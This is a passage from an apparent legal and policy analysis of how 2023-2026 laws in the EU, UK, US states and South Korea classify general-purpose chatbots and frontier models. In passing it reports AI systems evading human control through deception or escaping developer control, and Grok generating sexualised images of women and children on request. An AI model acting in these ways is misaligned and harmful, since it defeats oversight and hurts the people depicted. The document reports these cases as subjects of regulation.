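The opinion is more definite about the consequences of unlawful training. A model can retain personal data in its parameters, even if nobody designed it to reveal that data. If it does, a company that deploys another developer's model should appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. The start-up with the hiring tool would have to look at where the training data came from and whether a court or authority had found a breach. If the developer has made the model anonymous, so that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the unlawful training should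 not affect the model's later operation.

The ICO treats collecting data from the web, developing a model and developing an application as three different purposes, even when one company does all three. An application that answers customers' emails and another that writes contracts can share a model, but each developer must explain why its own application needs personal data. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the ICO kept this position after consultation.

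The split works well for the shop owner who ranks applicants with a chatbot. The applicants sent in their CVs to be considered for a job, and ranking them serves that purpose. If the chatbot's provider then trains its next model on the same CVs, it has to justify that separate purpose on its own.

Splitting doesn't clarify the purpose of the original training. The ICO warns that developers who give a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will probably struggle to show why they need particular data. It wants them to consider what kinds of deployment could result and what the model will be able to do. Describing likely uses is much less work than the testing that France's "possible use" rule would have required, but developers can still only guess what those uses will be. According to Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*, respondents disagreed about what counts as a specified purpose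 for training, and the ICO was considering further guidance.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended law would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided that people's own interests don't override them. This would help a company facing the Garante's objection about legal basis, but it would not remove the duty to specify a purpose. ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open in June 2026.

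### Validating a bank's model

American bank supervisors considered purpose from the user's perspective. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

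The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be based partly on judgement, but the output must be quantitative. For example, a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is a model.

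Development should begin with a clear statement of purpose. People who did not build the model, and have no stake in the result, should then validate it, meaning that they check whether it performs as expected for its business use. They examine three things:

1. Whether the design is sound, including the theory, the choice of variables and the relevance of the data.
2. Whether the model keeps working as products, customers and markets change.
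3. Whether its estimates match what actually happened.

If a model gives each of 10,000 car-loan customers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. A total of 210 is consistent with the estimate, but if the total is 400, the model or the bank's assumptions about its customers are wrong, and the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. Good results on car loans don't show that the model works for mortgages, so the bank also has to check any use beyond the original scope.

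Banks that bought a model had to validate their own use of it. The seller was supposed to explain the model's design and intended use, supply test results and say where it might not work. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on making small changes to the inputs to see how the output changed, or on comparing the results with another model's.

### Why a purchased chatbot doesn't fit

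A bank that buys access to a general chatbot can't get a useful statement of intended use from the provider, because the bank's staff decide the use as they type. One employee may use it to summarise a loan file and another to draft a reply to a complaint. Neither output is a quantitative estimate, so under the 2011 definition the chatbot may not count as a model in either case. It is more likely to count as one if an employee asks for an applicant's chance of default and gets a percentage.

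Validating that percentage would be difficult too. The chatbot has no fixed list of variables for the bank to examine, and the bank usually can't inspect the training data. Small changes in wording can change the answer substantially, as the insulin tests showed. The provider may also update the model before the bank has a year of defaults to compare with the percentage. The complaint letter has no later event to check it against.

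A bank can validate a chatbot for one narrow use. To test how well it reads applicants' incomes from payslips, for example, the bank can compare its answers with employees' readings of 2,000 payslips, and repeat the test after each update. The test would not show how well the chatbot handles complaint letters. The 2011 method therefore works for a tool built on a chatbot for one purpose, but not for a chatbot that employees can use for anything.

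In October 2025 the CBA (2025), an American trade association for consumer banks, asked the federal government to clarify how the guidance on models and outside suppliers applied to AI.

### The 2026 revision

The three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI models and agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence. It describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving", and so "not within the scope of this guidance".

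| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules without an underlying theory |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific rule | Excluded |
| Other AI | Covered if it fits the definition | Covered if it fits the definition |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

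For the models that remain under the guidance, the agencies still recommend starting with a clear statement of purpose, and warn that using a model beyond that purpose adds risk. But they said they would not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The exclusion depends on the technology, so the guidance covers a traditional statistical model that estimates defaults but not a chatbot that produces the same estimate. The chatbot is probably harder to check. The agencies understandably excluded chatbots because the old tests fit them badly, but the exclusion did not give banks better tests.

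Banks were still responsible for tools outside the guidance. Under the same footnote, they are to use their own risk management to choose controls for those tools, and Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, stresses that general expectations about risk management still apply. The agencies also promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group separately published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

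On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which an executive order had substituted for "artificial intelligence" a few weeks earlier. Its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can access and when a person must review its work.

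Purpose thus became part of the supervision of generative AI again within seven months, but the bank now defines it for each use. This is more workable than asking the chatbot's maker to define it, because a bank can block the chatbot from its payment system or allow it only to draft letters. The OCC also suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says a simple rule-based program that can start payments, for example, may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That reasoning does not fit well with the April exclusion, which depended on the type of technology.

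The framework guides only the OCC's examiners and creates no binding requirements for banks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want more regulation from Congress, whereas the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### Financial information and regulated advice in Britain

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to enforce a boundary between investment information and advice, much like the one between health information and medical treatment. A business generally needs authorisation to advise people on investments, but not to give them neutral information. Under the FCA's guidance, the distinction depends on what the business communicates. Explaining how a bond fund works is information, while recommending that a customer buy a particular fund is advice. The medium usually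 makes no difference, so advice can also come from interactive software.

A chatbot can cross this boundary within a single conversation. For example, a customer might ask what a bond fund is, then enter her age, savings and retirement date and ask whether to sell her bank shares to buy one. If the chatbot recommends the sale, it has probably gone beyond providing information, even if a notice says that it doesn't give advice. In American medical device law, by contrast, the argument over ChatGPT Health is largely about what OpenAI intends.

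In April 2026 the FCA introduced a middle category called targeted support. Authorised firms with the right permission can make suggestions designed for a group of customers with similar circumstances, such as people who hold large amounts of cash, without fully assessing each person. This suits a firm that prepares its suggestions in advance. A general chatbot easily falls outside the category because it adapts its answer to whatever personal details the customer provides.

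If a bank puts such a chatbot in its app, the bank is responsible for the advice, whichever company made the model. The FCA has said it prefers to apply existing rules to AI rather than write new ones, which is easier when every firm it supervises already has duties to its customers. The bank can limit the chatbot to general explanations or pass the second question to a human adviser. Like American banks, the bank still depends on the provider for information about the model's faults.

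Making the regulated firm responsible works better for general-purpose models than the other two methods. Nobody has to predict a model's uses when it is trained, as purpose limitation requires, and the rules still apply to the firm when the technology changes. But this method applies only where there is a regulated firm. A customer who asks a general chatbot instead of the bank's app may get the same recommendation from a company that the FCA has never authorised and that says it isn't giving financial advice.

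## Online service laws and chatbots, 2023 to 2026

The company behind a general chatbot runs an online service, even if it is not a bank, an investment firm or a device maker. The EU passed a general law for online services in 2022 and the UK passed one in 2023, and both sort services by type. Their drafters mostly had in mind social networks, marketplaces and search engines, which pass on what other people have written. A chatbot writes its own answers, but it may also search the web or let users share what they have made with it, so it partly resembles several types of service.

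### The Digital Services Act's categories

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies only to "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information. Three definitions matter for chatbots, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces them:

- A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. Online photo storage is an example.
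- An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request, as a social network does. A service doesn't become a platform if public sharing is only a minor feature that can't work without the rest of the service.
- An online search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format".

Under the DSA, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The number of users determines which services have the heaviest duties under the DSA, whereas it is only one of several factors in the AI Act.

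ChatGPT's search feature quickly passed the user threshold. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI reported an average of 11.2 million monthly EU users for one six-month period and 41.3 million for the next, which ended in March 2025. The average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) put the figure published in April 2026 at around 159 million. The latest figure, on the company's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

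All these figures leave out people who use ChatGPT without its search features. Under the DSA, an active user of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen indexed information in response, so OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. ChatGPT's total EU audience must be larger, but no published figure shows by how much.

### Search engine, platform or neither

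The Commission began its assessment in October 2025, when a spokesperson said it would decide such questions "case by case" (Euronews, 2025). It hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but took until the end of August. The difficulty was deciding whether a service that composes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine, since the number of users was never in doubt.

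There is a strong case for calling ChatGPT a search engine when it searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that the definition of a search engine accepts results in any format. European legislators had also considered this case by 2024. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a recital of the AI Act which says that a chatbot may be used to provide a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single answer.

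Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT does much the same job when it answers without searching. The model learned from a large part of the internet and can recall facts stored in its parameters, which they compare to a search engine's index. This argument fits the text less well, because a model that answers from its parameters isn't searching any website. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the human rights lawyer Joan Barata argued instead that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

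ChatGPT is also partly a platform, because users can build "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and share them with others. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, and want OpenAI to assess the risks of both. They admit that nobody outside the company knows how many people use custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether the platform side would reach 45 million users by itself.

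The platform label might have helped OpenAI avoid liability for ChatGPT's answers. Hosting services, including platforms, are generally not liable for illegal material that their users store, provided they don't know about it or remove it promptly once they do. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content. But the exemption covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have persuaded a court that this describes a sentence written by its own model.

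On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service in that tier. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web". *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contest this description. The additional duties apply from January 2027.

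### Whether the duties reach the whole chatbot

MLex reported that a group of members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps. The press release doesn't settle these questions. The Commission had not published the decision itself by 3 September, when Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, commented on it in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

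On a narrow reading, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only ChatGPT's search function. Stan, relaying a report by Politico, gives the example of a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT who the candidates are, the DSA should apply to the answer. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the DSA may not apply, although misinformation could do more damage in that discussion.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking but not its private messages. This suggests that a designation can cover only part of an app. But Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from the design of its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat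 function could be a related system. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate related systems "where applicable".

The broader reading seems to fit better with how the product works. ChatGPT can now search the web automatically, so users no longer have to choose a search mode. If a parent asks about an insulin dose, the chatbot might look up a hospital's guidance or answer without searching, and the parent may not notice which. OpenAI could hardly assess the risk of one kind of answer without studying the model that produces both. Even on this reading, the chat function would count only as a source of risk to the search service, and the Commission or a court could still take the narrower view.

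Neither reading gives the parent a right to a correct dose. The DSA requires OpenAI to look for effects across society, including on physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures against them. That could lead the company to test its medical answers, but there is no minimum standard for it to meet.

Some search engine duties also fit a chatbot badly. Very large services that recommend content must offer a version that isn't based on profiling the user. A user could switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, but as Olaizola Rosenblat observes, people may reveal their job, health and politics in a single conversation, and the chatbot uses all of it in its next answer. Companies must also publish the main criteria they use to target an advertisement at particular groups of people. Advertisers on ChatGPT instead supply "context hints" about the conversations where their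 products may be relevant, and OpenAI might argue that a hint describes a conversation and not a group.

The designation still shows an advantage of classifying services by what they do. OpenAI couldn't have avoided it by calling ChatGPT an assistant. The law firm Burges Salmon writes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that the test depends on function rather than label, and it expects the makers of other assistants to take notice. A company could avoid designation by removing web search, but its chatbot would be much less useful. The drawback of this approach is that web search triggers the law, while many of the risks come from the rest of the product.

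### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers "user-to-user" services, search services and services that publish pornography. A service is user-to-user if one user may encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared there. Social networks and forums fit this definition, but a conversation with a chatbot is normally seen by only one user.

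Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in an open letter in November 2024 which chatbots it considered covered. A service is user-to-user if its users can share a chatbot's text or images with each other on it, or build chatbots for other people to talk to. A chatbot that searches more than one website or database can be a search service, and one that can produce pornography may need to check users' ages. Ofcom later confirmed that a chatbot with none of these features falls outside the Act.

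Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how odd the boundary was. It is built into the social network X and also has its own app and website. Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or in bikinis, and it posted many of the results publicly. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It could do so because X is a user-to-user service, and the Act treats content that a user makes with an automated tool as the user's own.

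The separate Grok app could produce similar pictures for one person at a time. In early February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app because of the way the Act applied to chatbots. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom's power over the same picture from the same model therefore depended on whether the picture appeared in a public reply or a private window.

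The EU could act against X more easily because it had designated X as a very large platform in 2023. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's role on the platform. According to Agence Europe, it had already suggested that the DSA could cover an AI model built into a designated service. But the private app would have raised much the same question under EU law as under UK law, since a chatbot that neither searches nor publishes is hard to describe as an intermediary.

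In February the British government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, proposed to let ministers extend the Act by regulations. Like the Czech presidency's 2022 plan for general-purpose systems, this left the detailed rules for later.

The change addresses the Grok case well, because a sexual image of a child is illegal whether or not anyone else sees it. It does less for other uses of a chatbot. Dangerous insulin advice, for example, usually isn't illegal, so a duty limited to illegal content wouldn't cover the parent's question.

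### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American states instead wrote new categories for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law on "AI companions" took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, on "companion chatbots", followed on 1 January 2026. The two laws define similar products quite differently.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The system gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs | The maker designed the system to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
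| Further features | Human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship over several conversations | Remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters |
| Exclusion for work tools | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance | Systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance |

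Suppose a widely used general assistant remembers past conversations and writes warmly. Most people use it for work, but one lonely user talks to it every evening. In California it probably counts as a companion chatbot, because the law depends on what the system can do, not what its maker intended. The exclusion for work tools probably doesn't cover it, since it isn't used *only* for work. A start-up's hiring tool should qualify for the exclusion, even if it runs on the same model.

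New York's definition is narrower because it requires all three features, and the assistant may rarely show one of them, asking about feelings unprompted. Its maker can also argue that it designed the assistant for everyday tasks and not to simulate a relationship. If the maker advertises it mainly as a way to save time, the exclusion may apply however the lonely user uses it. New York has in effect brought back intended purpose, with the same weakness as in device law, because the maker can influence whether the law applies by choosing how to market the product.

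Most of the duties under California's broad test are fairly light. Heavier ones would make its breadth a serious problem. California and New York both require operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. California requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and operators must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. A general assistant can do these things without becoming worse at ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. Covering too many products therefore does less harm than leaving out a product that a suicidal teenager uses.

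California's exclusion for video games also addresses generality directly. A game character is exempt only if it keeps to the subject of the game and can't discuss matters such as mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A studio that uses a general-purpose model for a wizard character must therefore restrict what the wizard can discuss to qualify for the exemption, even though its product is a game.

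### A ban defined by output

After the Grok episode, a 2026 EU regulation amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. The category depends on the system's output, regardless of whether the product is a search engine, a platform or a private app.

A ban limited to systems *intended* for this purpose would have covered "nudify" apps, which advertise that they undress people in photographs, but not a general image generator. The EU therefore also prohibited providers from selling systems without reasonable measures to prevent such output. A provider can test its measures before release by requesting forbidden images in many different ways and counting how often the system produces them. How many failures are compatible with "reasonable" measures is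 still unsettled.

Consent is harder to test, because a photograph doesn't show whether the woman in it agreed to the request. A cautious provider will therefore probably block sexual images of all real people, including some that are lawful. Most people would accept that loss. The same method wouldn't work for insulin advice, because the right dose for one child could be dangerous for another, and a provider that blocked every answer containing a dose would also block the correct ones.

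## Laws based on decisions, computing power and company size, 2023 to 2026

A sexual image of a child is enough to show that a system has broken a ban, but a ranked list of names doesn't show whether a chatbot was used to reject job applicants or to sort party guests. Lawmakers who wanted to cover uses such as hiring, without relying on the maker's stated purpose, needed another way to define what a law covered. Colorado based its law on the decision that AI influences. The US federal government used the computing power needed to train a model, and California and New York added the size of the company. These categories haven't been very stable. By December 2026, a president had revoked one, a governor had vetoed another, and Colorado had rewritten its own before it took effect.

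### Colorado's "consequential decision"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was high-risk if, "when deployed", it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Any AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome was a substantial factor.

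Colorado's list resembles the EU's Annex III, but Colorado classified a system by what it did in use, while the EU classifies it by what the provider intended it to do.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact by race, age, disability and similar characteristics. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on training data, testing and limitations, and report any discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people in advance that AI would play a part in the decision. A rejected applicant could demand the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

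The Act excluded chatbots that answer questions and give recommendations, as long as their terms prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. But a chatbot lost the exclusion once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which is about as precise as a trigger can be for a general-purpose system. The shop owner who used a chatbot to rank applicants would have been the deployer of a high-risk system, whatever the chatbot's terms said. The same chatbot would have stayed unregulated when it wrote a birthday poem.

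The duties fitted less well. On a literal reading, the shop owner's one sentence also made the chatbot's maker the developer of a high-risk system, possibly without the maker knowing. The maker's duty of care covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", but the shop had less protection. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk programme and the yearly assessment only if, among other conditions, they used the system in ways the developer had disclosed as intended. If the maker had listed hiring as an inappropriate use, a shop with four employees would have needed the same paperwork as a large employer.

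### Delay and replacement

Legislators postponed the 2024 Act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged the Act in federal court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April with a temporary restraining order. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

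The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the idea of a consequential decision but drops legal services from the list of areas covered. It applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people.

Most of the preventive duties are gone, including the special duty of care against discrimination, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Developers must still describe a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must give notice before they use the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days, and that person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ordinary discrimination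 law still applies, but a developer is liable under it only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for.

The new Act excludes a chatbot if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in a consequential decision and it is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for that use. The Act doesn't specify whose intention counts. If "a person" includes the shop owner, typing "rank these applicants" ends the exclusion, and the shop owner owes the applicants a notice. If it means only the maker and its distributors, the exclusion still applies even though the shop owner broke the chatbot's terms, and the applicants may never learn that AI ranked them. The first reading seems much more sensible, but the wording allows the second. This question didn't arise under the 2024 Act, because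 the use alone ended the exclusion.

On either reading, the chatbot's maker can largely decide whether it owes deployers information, because it does so only if it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied the system for consequential decisions. This weakens the position of the start-up with the hiring tool. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, uses nearly the same case as an example. A company that builds an application on other companies' language models must obtain those companies' documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to its customers. But a maker that never offered its model for such uses does not have to write any documentation. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the start-up could still ask for it.

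A decision-based rule also has to distinguish tools that influence a decision from tools that only help with the paperwork. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so the shop owner could ask for a summary of each application without falling under the Act, but not for a ranking. Yet a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can keep her from getting the job, just as a low ranking can. The attorney general's office asked the public to choose between two tests of how much influence is enough. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, expects the choice to determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the Act.

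California's privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, set a different threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. They don't apply if someone who understands the output weighs it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules are also limited to fairly large businesses, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and companies that handle or sell a lot of personal data. A shop owner who reads the applications after the chatbot has ranked them would probably be exempt on both grounds in California but covered in Colorado, which has no exemption for small businesses.

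Colorado's revised draft rules of 6 October kept the January start. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses had received only a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

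### The 10^26 line

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that created a federal category called the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave as examples making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still qualified if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching those abilities.

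Nobody could apply the last part of that definition without testing a finished model. The order therefore set a provisional line for reporting, until the Commerce Department wrote a better one:

- more than 10^26 operations used to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data
- computing clusters with fast internal networking and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second

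A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text passes 10^26 operations at about 1.1 trillion parameters, ten times the size at which it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, their protections against theft of the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests.

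President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since the category existed only in an executive order, this took one signature.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have attached much heavier duties to the same computing threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

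The cost test would have weakened the bill as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in one year and half as much a few years later. The $100 million threshold would then correspond to 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would no longer cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, although it would be just as capable as before.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. His objection about small models is serious, but the one about settings is weaker, because a model that helps somebody make a pathogen is dangerous in any setting.

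### California and New York add revenue

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). SB 53 keeps the vetoed bill's computing-power threshold but drops its cost test, and it reserves the main duties for companies above a certain size.

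The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had annual gross revenue above $500 million. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, operations used in fine-tuning count towards the 10^26 threshold. Affiliates' income also counts towards the revenue threshold, so a company can't avoid being classed as large by moving its training into a subsidiary.

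Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, covering matters such as the model's kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The intended uses a developer states do not affect whether the law applies. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

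New York adopted nearly the same rules after a longer process. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

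| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
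| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new revenue test and penalties, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the old and new tests for models. The original Act also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Mondaq describes this provision as reaching models with "similar or equivalent capabilities". California's definition has no such provision, and MultiState reports that New York's final version matches California's.

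### The case for regulating the company

Both states moved towards the position of Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that regulation should target large developers. Many of the dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A company may let thieves copy its models' parameters, use a powerful model internally for months before release, or ignore a warning from its own staff. Rules for individual models deal poorly with such conduct, and a company can change its models faster than a legislature can change a threshold. Financial regulators already supervise large banks as institutions and also check their products.

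A test based on a company's revenue or research spending is also easy to apply, since accountants already measure both. It exempts universities and start-ups without requiring a regulator to decide which of their models are harmless.

An obvious objection to entity-based rules is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's finances. A firm of thirty people could distil a leading model, remove its safeguards and publish the parameters, yet have no duties under a purely entity-based rule. SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A small firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but not a safety framework. A small firm that stays below that threshold has no duties under the law, however dangerous its model is.

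Supporters can answer that new dangers will probably appear first at companies that can afford the largest training runs, so supervising those companies gives governments some warning before others catch up. That is a good reason to have an entity-based rule, but once the thirty people have caught up, a state would need a rule about dangerous capabilities or about publishing parameters to cover them.

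The choice of measure also affects which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording uses research spending, while California and New York use revenue. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, so it is not a large developer in either state, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. A spending test would cover it. Revenue also lags a company's current size, because both laws use the figure from the previous calendar year.

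### South Korea's two lists

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI by both use and computing power. Its "high-impact" category covers uses in areas including health care, energy, transport, public services, and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions. Companies that offer such systems must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, and have people supervise the system. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by government decree, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor for accidents. These duties apply to such systems only if they also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced and risky they are. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

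This structure resembles the EU's, but with a compute threshold ten times higher and much lighter penalties. Its weak point for general-purpose systems is how it divides roles. The duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built with it, so an employer that uses somebody else's chatbot to choose staff is probably just a user, with no duties towards the applicants.

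### The White House accord and pre-emption

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 but did not create a legal category. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

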